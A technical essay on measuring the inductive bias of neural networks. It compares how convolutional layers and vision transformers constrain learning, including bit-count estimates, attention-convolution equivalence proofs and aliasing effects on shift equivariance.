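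An older way of quantifying bias ties it to expressivity. In *Quantifying Inductive Bias* (1988), David Haussler used the VC dimension and the related growth function, which counts the ways a class can label a given number of points. A class that allows fewer labellings has a stronger bias, and adding functions to it can only weaken that bias. Rules that require certain attributes and ignore the rest, such as "hot and dull", can produce only 27 of the 256 possible labellings of the oatmeal bowls, so a learner restricted to them has a strong bias even if the right rule is not among them. Haussler also measured preferences for simpler rules within a class.

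Boopathy and colleagues conclude that, under their definition, making a model class more expressive can either raise or lower the inductive bias it supplies for a given task. The direction depends on whether the extra functions are relevant to that task. Their example is that some ViTs outperform CNNs on ImageNet, although ViTs are arguably less constrained.

### How the estimate reaches $10^{41}$ bits

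Sampling functions and testing them is impractical when only a tiny fraction generalise well, so Boopathy and colleagues derive an upper bound on the inductive bias in bits and then approximate that bound.

Take a function $h$ that fits the training data, and the true function $h^*$. At a training image the two agree. Between there and a nearby test image they can drift apart, but only at a limited rate if both are smooth, and the closer $h$ is to $h^*$ overall, the lower the rate. Averaged over all test images, this gives

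$$\text{test error of } h \;\le\; L \cdot W \cdot \text{distance}(h, h^*)$$

where $W$ is the average distance from the test images to the training images matched with them (the Wasserstein distance), and $L$ reflects how sharply the functions and the loss can change. Every fitting function within $\varepsilon/(LW)$ of the truth therefore reaches the target. Functions further away may reach it too, which is why counting only the near ones gives an upper bound on the bits.

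Calculating the bound requires the size of the space. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 values, but photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. Boopathy and colleagues estimate this smaller number, the intrinsic dimension $m$, from the distances between neighbouring images. Their estimates are 14 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 27 for CIFAR-10 and 48 for ImageNet. They assume that the images of each class evenly cover an $m$-dimensional sphere, and that the spheres of different classes do not overlap.

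The hypothesis space contains all band-limited functions on these spheres, which are sums of waves no finer than the distance between classes. The number of permitted waves, $E$, grows like $M^m$, where $M$ is the highest frequency. With $d$ classes, there are $d$ outputs on each of $d$ spheres, and each wave needs two coefficients per output, so the space has $2d^2E$ dimensions.

Each training image fixes the $d$ outputs at one point and so removes $d$ dimensions. After $n$ images, $2d^2E - nd$ are left. Boopathy and colleagues treat the functions that fit as a disc with this many dimensions and some radius $R$. Halving the radius of a disc leaves 1/4 of its area in two dimensions, 1/8 of its volume in three, and $2^{-k}$ in $k$. The share of fitting functions close enough to the truth is then $\varepsilon/(LWR)$ raised to the power of the remaining dimensions, so

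$$\tilde I \approx (2d^2E - nd)\,\log_2\frac{L\,W\,R}{\varepsilon}$$

The last quantity is $W$, which shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/m}$ as the training set size $n$ grows. Halving the gaps between points takes twice as many points on a line, but $2^m$ times as many in $m$ dimensions. For ImageNet, that is about 280 trillion times as many images.

We can work out the size of the first factor from two values in the appendix. For ImageNet, it gives $2.48 \times 10^{41}$ bits for a 10% error and $2.81 \times 10^{41}$ bits for 1%, though it prints the exponent as 43, apparently by mistake. Cutting $\varepsilon$ tenfold adds $\log_2 10 = 3.3$ bits per dimension, so there must be about $10^{40}$ dimensions. The 1.28 million training images, with 1,000 outputs each, remove about $10^9$ of them.

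Training data contribute so little because, without a strong inductive bias, a model can learn from each image only about very similar images. Boopathy and colleagues estimate that it would need about $10^{153}$ examples to cover the space of ImageNet images closely enough to generalise.

The exponential growth has the same cause. If we divide each direction of variation into ten steps, $m$ directions give $10^m$ cells, and a function may have a different output in each. MNIST needs about $10^{16}$ bits and CIFAR-10 about $3 \times 10^{32}$. Omniglot, in which a learner sees one example of each of 20 handwritten characters and must recognise further examples, needs about $10^{145}$, because the input is a set of 20 images and their dimensions add up. Even two MNIST digits presented together need about $10^{26}$ bits. Anyone who knows that the digits are unrelated can solve two small problems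 instead. Boopathy and colleagues suggest that neural networks may supply so much bias by breaking the input into parts with fewer dimensions.

These totals are hard to relate to actual networks. A network with 600 million 32-bit parameters takes up about $2 \times 10^{10}$ bits, so it cannot contain $10^{41}$. The total is so large because almost no band-limited function could fit into a computer, and most of the $10^{41}$ bits come from excluding those that could not. Every practical model, whether a CNN or a ViT, excludes these functions.

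The estimate also doesn't depend on what the target function looks like. Boopathy and colleagues consider a version of ImageNet where the right answer for every image is a row of zeros, and another where the target is a random function from the hypothesis space. With the space held fixed, both need exactly as many bits as the real ImageNet. The same was true in the three-bit example, where "first bit" and "majority" were both 4 bits short under an equal spread. So although the definition is about a task, the estimate depends on the images, the number of classes and the training set, not on whether the labels follow a simple pattern.

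### Test accuracy in other units

Boopathy and colleagues also use the formula to calculate how much bias a particular model supplies. They set $\varepsilon$ to the model's test error and calculate how many bits a model would need to reach that error. The table gives their results for ImageNet. The last column gives the error rate that produces each figure, which we can recover from the two values in the appendix.

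| Model | Bits supplied ($\times 10^{41}$) | Implied test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 2.063 | over 100% |
| AlexNet (a CNN from 2012) | 2.290 | about 38% |
| ResNet-50 (a CNN with 50 layers) | 2.362 | about 23% |
| BiT-L (a much larger CNN) | 2.449 | about 12.4% |
| ViT-H/14 (a large vision transformer) | 2.461 | about 11.4% |

The second column is the third column converted to a logarithmic scale. Saying that ViT-H/14 supplied more inductive bias than BiT-L therefore only means that it made fewer errors, so the extra bias cannot explain why it did. Boopathy and colleagues are open about the conversion, but it means that their evidence for the claim about expressivity is just the accuracy result. The claim still makes sense as a matter of definition, because the formula does not tie the bias a class supplies to the size of the class.

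The figure in the linear row looks like a mistake, since no real error rate produces it. The definition hardly applies to that row anyway, because it assumes a perfect fit to the training data, and a linear classifier does not come close to one on ImageNet. The other rows also apply the formula to the share of misclassified images, but the theorem needs a loss that behaves like squared error, and according to the appendix this share does not.

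The appendix cites a publication for each accuracy but doesn't list the accuracies. The implied errors for the last two rows match the errors Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported for networks pretrained on about 300 million labelled images from outside ImageNet. The formula still uses the size of ImageNet's training set as $n$ for every model, so the table counts the effect of those 300 million images as the model's bias.

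This is consistent with the definition of inductive bias as anything other than the training data, but it makes the comparison with ResNet-50 a poor guide to the effect of architecture, because ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. Counting the additional images as data would hardly help, since raising $n$ from 1.28 million to 300 million lowers the figure for ViT-H/14 by only about $0.016 \times 10^{41}$ bits, a sixth of its lead over ResNet-50. In 48 dimensions, even 200 times as many images make little difference to the formula's result, although they can make a large difference to a real network.

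In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested how much starting weights can affect learning without any change of architecture. They applied meta-learning, which tunes a network's starting weights on many related tasks so that it learns the next one quickly, to 430 small models of four types. One task was to learn a simple concept, such as "red and not striped", from five labelled pictures. Starting from random weights, a fully connected network reached 63.5% accuracy, while a CNN and a transformer reached about 72%. With tuned starting weights, all four types scored between 82% and 86%, and the transformer scored highest.

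So on this task the starting weights mattered more than the architecture. All four types failed on tasks far from those used for tuning. A single figure for a pretrained ViT combines the effects of its starting weights and its architecture.

### Sampling functions instead of bounding them

Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, return to drawing functions and testing them directly. They explicitly choose a hypothesis space, defined as a probability distribution over functions already fitted to the training data, and ask how likely a function drawn from it is to reach the target error.

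They tried two such spaces. The first contains very flexible smooth functions, generated with a Gaussian kernel, that follow the training data and vary at random elsewhere. The second contains fully connected networks with nine layers of 512 units, with each network trained by gradient descent from different random weights. They drew 100,000 functions from the first space and 100 from the second.

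Usually, few or none of the draws reach the target. Boopathy and colleagues therefore fit a scaled non-central chi-squared distribution, with three adjustable parameters, to the draws' test errors and estimate the probability of reaching the target from its lower tail. This choice of distribution is partly justified because the squared test error in the kernel space is a sum of squares of normally distributed quantities.

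| Task | Neural network space (bits) | Kernel space (bits) | Upper bound from 2023 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1.0 | 29 | $4.41 \times 10^{9}$ |
| MNIST | 37.6 | 2,568 | $1.48 \times 10^{16}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 327.3 | 2,670 | $3.43 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Omniglot | 1,925.6 | 2,857 | $1.79 \times 10^{145}$ |

The pendulum and Omniglot tasks differ slightly between the two papers. The order of the tasks is unchanged, but the figure for MNIST falls by 12 orders of magnitude in one space and by 14 in the other, partly because an estimate has replaced an upper bound and partly because the new spaces are probably narrower than the old one.

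The figures for the neural network space are the lowest because that space already includes much of what we normally call inductive bias. Each hypothesis drawn from it is a neural network trained by gradient descent, so the 37.6 bits for MNIST measure only the additional bias the task requires. Boopathy and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two spaces that using a neural network at all contributes far more bias than choosing one network architecture over another. A task's inductive bias complexity is therefore defined only relative to a hypothesis space.

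Nearly all of the new figures are extrapolations. With 100 draws, one can directly observe probabilities only down to about 1 in 100, or 6.6 bits, and 100,000 draws extend this to 16.6 bits. Every sampled figure in the table except the 1.0 lies beyond these limits and depends on the far tail of the fitted curve. The paper proves a bound on the estimation error, but the bound includes a term for how badly the curve fits, including in the tail.

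Boopathy and colleagues then repeated the 2023 exercise, converting the published accuracies of various models into bits, using the neural network space. The models did not include a vision transformer. Many scored zero. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier, a fully connected network, AlexNet and two more elaborate CNNs all scored zero, and only DenseNet, a later CNN, scored higher, with 7.2 bits. According to the paper, the other models scored zero because random draws from the space already outperform them, so their architectures add nothing.

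This is hard to believe if "outperform" means higher accuracy. The draws are fully connected networks, and Zhang and colleagues found that such a network did far worse on CIFAR-10 than a small AlexNet. A more likely cause is the conversion from accuracy to squared error. The method needs squared errors, but publications report accuracies, so Boopathy and colleagues set the squared error of a model with accuracy $a$ to $1-a$.

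Squared error and accuracy are on different scales. Suppose squared error is averaged over the ten outputs, the default in common software. A network that outputs 0.1 for every class, whatever the image, then has an error of $(0.9^2 + 9 \times 0.1^2)/10 = 0.09$. The conversion equates this with an accuracy of 91%, so a network that ignores its input would beat a CNN with 89% accuracy. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that architecture contributes nothing.

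### A theorem about bias and expressivity

Lauw, Macias and colleagues (2019) prove in *The Bias-Expressivity Trade-off* that no algorithm can be both highly biased and highly expressive. This does not directly contradict the idea that a more expressive model can have the more useful bias, because they define both "bias" and "expressivity" differently.

They describe learning as a search through a finite set $\Omega$ of possible results, for instance all 256 functions of three bits. A target $t$ consists of the $k$ results that would count as a success. Given a dataset, the algorithm returns each possible result with some probability. Averaging these probabilities over the steps of the search and over many datasets gives a distribution $\bar P$. Bias is the algorithm's advantage over blind guessing:

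$$\text{Bias} = \bar P(t) - \frac{k}{|\Omega|}$$

This bias sums to zero over all possible targets of the same size, so an advantage on some targets always comes with a disadvantage on others. This result is similar to the no-free-lunch theorem.

Their measure of expressivity is the entropy $H$ of $\bar P$, which shows how widely the algorithm's results are spread. It is 0 bits if the algorithm always returns the same result and $\log_2|\Omega|$ if all results are equally likely. The trade-off is

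$$H \le \log_2|\Omega| - 2\,\text{Bias}^2$$

An algorithm that hits the target most of the time cannot also spread its results evenly over everything else.

The inequality sets only an upper limit on entropy. For example, if there are 256 possible functions and only one is correct, a learner that always returns the same wrong function has an entropy of 0 and a bias slightly below zero. A second learner, which returns the correct function 67% of the time and each of 15 others about 2% of the time, has an entropy of 2.2 bits and a bias of 0.67. It is therefore both more expressive and more biased towards the target than the first. At that level of bias, the theorem's upper limit is 7.1 bits, and a sharper version in the same paper lowers it to 3.5.

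Lauw and colleagues list the range of entropies possible at each level of bias. In this example, an algorithm with no bias can have an entropy anywhere from 0.04 bits to the full 8. The largest possible bias forces the entropy to 0, but between the extremes the ranges overlap widely.

The entropy of results also differs from the size of a model class. A ViT can represent an enormous variety of functions, but training it repeatedly on different samples of the same kind of photograph may produce much the same classifier each time, in which case the entropy is low. Similarly, the CNNs that memorised random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiments would produce enormously varied results if the datasets included random labels, but much less varied results if all the labels were correct.

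The theorem does constrain a learner that has to serve many tasks. Such a learner must produce different results for different tasks, so it cannot strongly favour any one result on average. It can still do well on every task, because the target changes along with the data, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed target.

### Measures from 2025 and 2026

A measure of inductive bias must use something other than test accuracy to avoid the circularity of the ImageNet table. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) use the weights, estimating the probability that random starting weights would give, without any training, a network that behaves almost exactly like a particular trained one. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability is a number of bits, like the number that the Occam bound assigns to a function.

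The method starts at the trained weights and moves away in random directions until the network's outputs change by more than a small threshold. It calculates the size of the surrounding region from these distances. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the probability came to 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or about 1.2 billion bits. That is roughly 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 that computers commonly use to store one. Random directions mostly miss the longest parts of the region, so the method tends to underestimate its size and overestimate the number of bits.

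A comparison between two networks is more informative than the totals. Scherlis and Belrose trained one CNN on CIFAR-10 normally and a second, "poisoned" version that was also rewarded for doing badly on a set of held-out images. Both had low training loss, but the poisoned network generalised worse, and by the end of training it occupied a smaller region and so took more bits to specify. The difference in size was visible even on training images where the two networks behaved alike. This measure can therefore reveal poor generalisation without using test labels. So far, though, it has been used to compare two versions of one architecture, not a CNN with a ViT.

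*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* comes closest to the original definition, because it estimates how many settings of a network's weights fit the training data and how well those settings generalise. This is feasible only for small networks, so the paper uses CNNs with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either $+1$ or $-1$. It uses a sampling algorithm from statistical physics to estimate the number of settings that fit the training data perfectly at each level of test accuracy. The table compares the most common test accuracy among these settings with the test accuracy from gradient descent, for the basic network on MNIST.

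| Training images | Most common accuracy among fitting settings | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. With 600 images, a typical setting of the weights that fits the training data is right three times out of four. This part of the bias comes from the architecture, because the weights were selected only for fitting the data. The optimiser contributes the remaining 13.5 points, down from 30 points with 30 images. This gap also narrowed as the training set grew in most of the other networks and datasets. Converting a model's final accuracy into bits cannot separate the architecture's contribution from the optimiser's.

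The paper warns against treating such counts as a basic explanation of generalisation. It calls the volume of good solutions "either tautological or ill-defined" in that role, because the training set alone does not determine which solutions are good. That depends on the test data, as does inductive bias complexity.

*Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (2026) derives a separate term for the mismatch between an algorithm's bias and its task. It is still unclear how this term relates to earlier findings on bias and sample size.

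Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, object to measuring inductive bias with any single number, because a total in bits gives no way to test competing ideas about where a bias comes from. They try to recover the form of the bias instead. If training ends at weights where the loss still has a slope, they assume that some hidden penalty balances that slope, and they look for the penalty that fits best. For linear regression with early stopping, the method recovered the penalty on large weights that theory predicts.

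Rudoler and colleagues also applied the method to 480 networks trained on MNIST with varying amounts of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. The best-fitting penalty on large weights was positive in every network, including those trained without dropout, so a fitted penalty alone does not show what caused it. To test a suspected cause, they recommend removing it, adding the estimated penalty explicitly, and retraining to see whether the same network results.

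## What convolution and self-attention fix in advance

We can work out much of what an architecture assumes from the equations of its layers, before any training. For a convolutional layer, the easiest way is to start with a fully connected layer and constrain its weights until it becomes a convolution.

### From a fully connected layer to a convolution

A fully connected layer can turn an 8 by 8 greyscale image into another 8 by 8 grid of numbers. Each of the 64 outputs is a weighted sum of all 64 pixels with its own weights, so the layer has 4,096 weights, ignoring the constant usually added to each output. The layer can compute any linear map from one grid to the other, such as mirroring the image or blanking out its lower half.

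Next, we keep only the connections between each output and the 3 by 3 block of pixels around its position. An output in the interior keeps nine weights, one on an edge six and one in a corner four, which leaves 484 in total. The layer can no longer mirror the image, because that requires moving pixels from one side to the other. It can still blank out the lower half, because each output has its own weights.

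Finally, make the weights equal across positions, so that "the pixel to the left" counts the same everywhere. Nine weights remain, and blanking out the lower half is no longer possible. The two steps also work in the opposite order, and either one can be taken without the other:

| Connections | Own weights at each position | Same weights at every position |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 4,096 | 225 |
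| 3 by 3 neighbourhood | 484 | 9 |

The 225 comes from the 15 × 15 possible offsets between an output and a pixel. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, ties the weights first. For an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, this reduces the number of weights from $10^{12}$ to about 4 million, and limiting each output to a 3 by 3 window then reduces it to 9. Real layers apply many filters, but a 3 by 3 layer that turns a colour image into 64 output maps still has only 1,792 parameters, whatever the size of the image.

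Weight sharing is equivalent to translation equivariance, at least for linear layers. If the input is a black image with one bright pixel, the output is a picture of all the weights attached to that pixel. In an equivariant layer, moving the bright pixel one step moves this picture one step without changing it, so the weights at the new position must equal those at the old one. Dive into Deep Learning proves both directions of the equivalence for an infinite grid, which has no edges for a shifted image to cross.

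The proof of translation equivariance does not use locality. Raschka, in *Large Training Sets for Vision Transformers*, credits a CNN's equivariance to local connections, weight sharing and layer-by-layer processing together, but weight sharing is enough. Weiler, in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*, calls locality an independent design choice. Its separate effect is that, with small filters, the responses to one part of an image can move without the rest. If a dog walks across a lawn, the responses to the dog move with it and the responses to the lawn stay put, except where a filter covers some of both.

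Stacking convolutional layers partly restores the long-range dependence that locality removes. Each 3 by 3 layer extends the reach by one pixel in each direction, so after seven layers an output in one corner of the small image can depend on the opposite corner. An image 224 pixels wide would need 223 layers, though shrinking the feature maps between layers reduces that number.

Stacking convolutional layers does not restore the ability to treat positions differently, which weight sharing removes. Dive into Deep Learning has an exercise in which a digit appears in one of nine cells and the task is to identify the cell. A CNN that averages its final maps over all positions cannot do this on a grid that wraps around, because its output is the same wherever the digit is. The network can do the task if its final layer instead has separate weights for each position in the maps.

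### What self-attention leaves open and what it fixes

Let $X$ be a table with one row of numbers for each of $N$ patches. Three learned matrices turn each row into a query, a key and a value, so that $Q = XW_Q$, $K = XW_K$ and $V = XW_V$. Self-attention then computes

$$\text{Attention}(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Row $i$, column $j$ of $QK^\top$ is the dot product of patch $i$'s query with patch $j$'s key, and each of these vectors has $d_k$ entries. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides each result by the row's total, giving positive weights that add up to one. The output for patch $i$ is the average of all the value vectors, using the weights in row $i$.

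In a convolution, the mixing weights are the parameters, so after training the left neighbour has the same weight in every image. In self-attention, the model uses its parameters to compute the mixing weights from each image, which is why *Convolutions and Self-Attention* (2021) describes the operation as a "dynamic" convolution. *Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors* (2025) treats the two as versions of one procedure that selects neighbours, weights them and adds them up. Convolution selects neighbours by position, while attention selects them by similarity of content, and the attention formula doesn't favour near patches over far ones.

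However, the formula still fixes a lot, because it applies the same three matrices to every patch. Attention therefore shares weights, as convolution does. ViT-Base, the smallest of the original models, represents each patch by 768 numbers. With 196 patches, a fully connected layer with the same input and output sizes would need 22.7 billion weights, while the attention layer has about 2.4 million.

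Attention also compares patches only two at a time, so the score for a pair cannot depend on what a third patch contains. Because the mixing weights are positive, one attention operation can average neighbours but cannot subtract one from another, as a simple edge detector does. Transformers overcome this limit on subtraction by running several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combining their outputs.

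Finally, self-attention is indifferent to order. If $P$ is a matrix that shuffles the rows of $X$, then

$$\text{Attention}(PX) = P\,\text{Attention}(X)$$

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves that shuffling the patches shuffles the outputs of plain self-attention in the same way. The shuffle reorders the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and therefore the rows and columns of the table of scores. Each patch still gives every other patch the same weight, so its output does not change. A ViT without position embeddings would therefore give the same label to a photograph and to a jumble of its patches. A CNN does not have this symmetry, so plain attention is more constrained in this respect.

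Position embeddings remove the constraint. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) uses this to relax the symmetry of a shift-invariant transformer by adding position vectors multiplied by a factor. The symmetry is exact when the factor is zero, and at other values the model can tell positions apart.

The original ViT makes very few assumptions about space. Dosovitskiy and colleagues say they add two-dimensional structure by hand at only two points. The first is cutting the image into square patches, which groups neighbouring pixels from the start. The second is adjusting the position vectors when a trained model is applied to larger images. A model trained on 14 by 14 patches has 196 position vectors, but an image of 512 by 512 pixels has 32 by 32 patches and needs 1,024, so the missing vectors are interpolated from the old ones on the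 two-dimensional grid.

The small fully connected network after each attention layer is also local and equivariant in a sense, because it processes each patch separately with the same weights. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried position embeddings that encode the two-dimensional layout of the patches, and saw no significant gain.

### Nine heads for a 3 by 3 filter

Since attention can put its weight anywhere, it should be able to put it where a convolution does. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that it can, by construction. They treat each pixel as a separate item and write the convolution at pixel $q$ as

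$$\text{Conv}(X)_q = \sum_{\Delta} X_{q+\Delta}\,W_\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ runs over the nine shifts from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$ and $W_\Delta$ holds the filter's weights for that shift. The construction assigns one head to each shift. If a head puts all its weight on the pixel at $q+\Delta$, it outputs that pixel's values multiplied by a matrix of its own. Setting this matrix to $W_\Delta$ and adding up the nine heads gives the convolution.

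A head must therefore find the pixel at its shift whatever the image shows. The construction sets the content part of the score to zero and keeps only a term for the relative position $\delta = k - q$ of another pixel $k$. It describes each relative position by three numbers, $r_\delta = (\|\delta\|^2, \delta_1, \delta_2)$, and gives the head a vector $v = -\alpha(1, -2\Delta_1, -2\Delta_2)$. Their dot product is

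$$v \cdot r_\delta = -\alpha\|\delta-\Delta\|^2 + \alpha\|\Delta\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every pixel, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining score peaks at $\delta = \Delta$ and falls with the squared distance from it. Away from the borders, the pixel at $\delta = \Delta$ gets 32% of the weight at $\alpha = 1$, 97% at $\alpha = 5$ and 99.98% at $\alpha = 10$.

The match is exact only as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Cordonnier and colleagues say that $\alpha = 46$ is enough in 32-bit arithmetic because the weights on other pixels then round to zero. Each adjacent pixel actually still gets about $10^{-20}$ of the weight, which the format can represent, but their conclusion holds because this is far below the rounding error.

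The theorem has several conditions:

- The layer needs $K^2$ heads for a $K$ by $K$ filter, and a relative position encoding with at least three numbers.
- Each head must be as wide as the number of output maps. Standard transformers split their width among the heads, which reduces the number of maps they can reproduce.
- The image needs a border of zeros. At the edge, a head's target pixel may not exist, and the softmax would spread the weight over pixels that do.
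- The filter moves one pixel at a time. Larger steps require an additional fixed pooling layer.

Cordonnier and colleagues also trained networks of six attention layers with nine heads each on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell with each constraint they removed. With the three-number encoding and attention scores that ignored content, the network reached 93.8%, the same as ResNet-18, a small CNN. It reached 91.8% with a freely learned position encoding, and 87.1% when the scores could also depend on content. The researchers suspect that the last version was harder to train because it had more parameters, and they expect that the gap can be closed.

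In another version, each head could also learn the shape of the region it covered. Removing 15 of the network's 54 heads left five of its six layers with fewer than nine heads each, too few to express every 3 by 3 filter. After some further training, accuracy returned to its earlier 93.4%. So the network did not need to be able to express every such filter to do about as well as a CNN.

### Why a real ViT need not contain a real CNN

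People often cite this theorem as proof that transformers are a superset of CNNs. What it shows is that a sufficiently large attention layer of the right kind can reproduce a given convolutional layer. An actual ViT differs from the construction in several ways, beginning with its use of patches instead of pixels. (An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and each head would have to score 2.5 billion pairs.)

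*Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) extended the construction to patches. A small filter near the edge of a patch needs pixels from the next patch, so each head fetches one patch from the surrounding 3 by 3 block, and a final matrix selects the pixels and applies the filter. Nine heads are enough for any filter less than twice as wide as a patch, whereas a 5 by 5 filter on single pixels would need 25 heads.

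Eight attention heads cannot represent every 3 by 3 filter. In the pixel version, each head contributes one spatial pattern multiplied by one set of weights, but a filter can use nine independent sets if the pixels have at least nine channels.

Li and colleagues take ViT-Base's 12 heads as a sign that their theory is realistic. But their theorem also requires each head to be as wide as the patch representation, which is 768 numbers in ViT-Base, and its heads have 64. The output must also hold the result for every pixel in the patch, so 64 maps at full resolution would take $256 \times 64 = 16{,}384$ numbers per patch. ViT-Base has 768, which is enough for three maps.

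The original ViT also lacks the relative position encoding. It adds an absolute position vector to each patch before computing the scores, so content and position pass through the same matrices. Li and colleagues say that their construction fails in this case. A wide enough network might still manage the task by keeping content and position in separate coordinates. But ViT-Base has no coordinates to spare, because its width is 768 and a colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels already contains 768 values.

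Depth is also a limit, because the construction uses one attention layer for each convolutional layer, and ViT-Base has 12 layers, compared with 50 in ResNet-50. ViT-Base may still be able to approximate a particular CNN in some other way, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

Li and colleagues conclude that ViTs do badly on small datasets because of how they generalise rather than what they can express. For layers that meet the conditions, this follows from the theorem. Their experiments also support this conclusion, since a ViT that started from the weights of a trained convolutional version did much better on small datasets than one that started from random weights.

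### How aliasing breaks a CNN's symmetry

Real CNNs do not have quite the symmetry that the derivation promises either. Sharing weights guarantees equivariance if the filter visits every position, but most CNNs also downsample, which means keeping only some of the positions. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a one-dimensional example with max-pooling, a common method that keeps the larger value of each pair:

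| | Input | After max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Shifted by one step | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |

The shift has wiped out the pattern. A classifier that averages the output would get 0.5 in one case and 1 in the other.

Max-pooling combines two operations. The first takes the larger value of every overlapping pair. For the repeating input 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, this gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, which shifts by the same amount as the input. The second keeps every other value, giving 0 1 0 1 or 1 1 1 1 depending on where it starts. This is an example of aliasing, in which variation too fine for the remaining samples to capture appears as a coarser pattern.

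Aliased patterns can move in the opposite direction to the input. If we keep every other sample of a wave with three cycles across eight samples, the result looks like a wave with one cycle. When the input moves right, this wave moves left, like the wheels in films that seem to turn backwards. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) derives the general rule for shifts and notes that rotation and other continuous transformations cause similar distortions.

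The remedy is to blur the signal before discarding samples. Averaging each value with its neighbours, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, turns the intermediate signal into the repeating pattern 0.5 0.75 1 0.75. Keeping every other value now gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 or 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, depending on where the sampling starts, and both average 0.75. Zhang found that repairing the symmetry this way in ResNet-50 made predictions more stable under shifts and raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

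Each time a CNN halves its resolution without blurring, the smallest shift for which it is exactly equivariant doubles. Zhang examined VGG, a CNN with five such steps, which is exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. The test images were 32 pixels wide, so equivariance was not exact for any shift smaller than the whole image. A ViT with 16-pixel patches and no position embeddings would be exactly equivariant to shifts of 16 pixels.

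Besides downsampling, another cause is a pointwise nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. ReLU preserves shifts by whole pixels but not by fractions of a pixel. For example, it turns a smooth wave sampled as 1, 0, −1, 0 into 1, 0, 0, 0, with an average of 0.25. Shifted by half a pixel, the same wave has the samples 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, and the average after ReLU is 0.35. The averages differ because cutting off the lower half of the wave creates sharp corners, which contain finer detail than the pixel grid can represent. Most shifts in practice are fractional, since a moving camera rarely moves the scene by a whole number of pixels.

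Blurring before downsampling does not solve this problem, because ReLU creates new fine detail afterwards, as *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) explains. In *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023), Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry replaced the nonlinearities with polynomials. Squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency, so a moderately finer grid can represent the result without aliasing, whereas no finite grid is fine enough for ReLU. Together with changes to the other layers, the polynomials made their CNN provably invariant to fractional shifts, as long as the image wraps around at the edges.

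Ordinary images don't wrap around, and the zeros that CNNs add at the borders provide information about position. If a filter adds up three neighbours in a row of ones, it outputs 3 everywhere except at the two ends, where it outputs 2. A second such layer outputs 5, 8, 9, 9 and so on from the left, so the border's effect reaches further inwards. Kayhan (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that CNNs can use this effect to detect absolute position far from the border, and that removing it helped most on small datasets.

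Aliasing affects ViTs too. Cutting an image into patches is equivalent to a convolution that moves a whole patch at a time, and Gruver and colleagues found that this step contributes the most to a ViT's equivariance error (although trained ViTs can end up more equivariant than CNNs). *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) removed most of the aliasing from a transformer that compares channels instead of patches. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 81.8%, while the share of predictions that stayed the same after a random half-pixel shift rose from 89.8% to 99.4%.

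### Why architectures do not line up on one scale

Architectures differ in the kind of inductive bias they have, so they can't simply be ranked by amount, with fully connected networks at the bottom, transformers in the middle and CNNs at the top. In the 8 by 8 image example, the layer with 225 shared weights and the layer with 484 local weights are both restricted versions of the fully connected layer, but neither contains the other. Of the two, only the layer with shared weights can shift the whole image five pixels to the right, and only the layer with local weights can blank out the lower half.

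Having fewer weights does not make the first layer's bias better or stronger in general. Local weights that differ by position might suit passport photographs, where the eyes are always in about the same place. Shared weights with a long reach would probably suit text, because a phrase means much the same wherever it occurs but may refer to something many sentences away.

Self-attention complicates the ranking further, since its differences from convolution run in several directions:

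| Layer | Reaches distant positions | Same parameters everywhere | Mixing weights depend on the image | Built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | yes | no | no | none |
| Local, own weights | no | no | no | none |
| Convolution, without downsampling | no | yes | no | shifts |
| Attention, no position embeddings | yes | yes | yes | any reordering |
| Attention, absolute position embeddings | yes | yes, apart from the embeddings | yes | none |

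One can still order architectures by a single property, such as symmetry. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) does this and finds that plain attention is equivariant to every reordering of its inputs, while masked attention, in which each item draws only on earlier ones, is equivariant only to translations. Attention without position embeddings is therefore more constrained than convolution in its symmetry, though less constrained in how far apart the items it combines can be.

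A ViT may therefore beat a CNN on photographs because its mixing weights change with the image, rather than because it assumes less. A plain convolutional layer cannot vary its weights with the image, however much data it is trained on.

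## Vision transformers and convolutional networks on image classification

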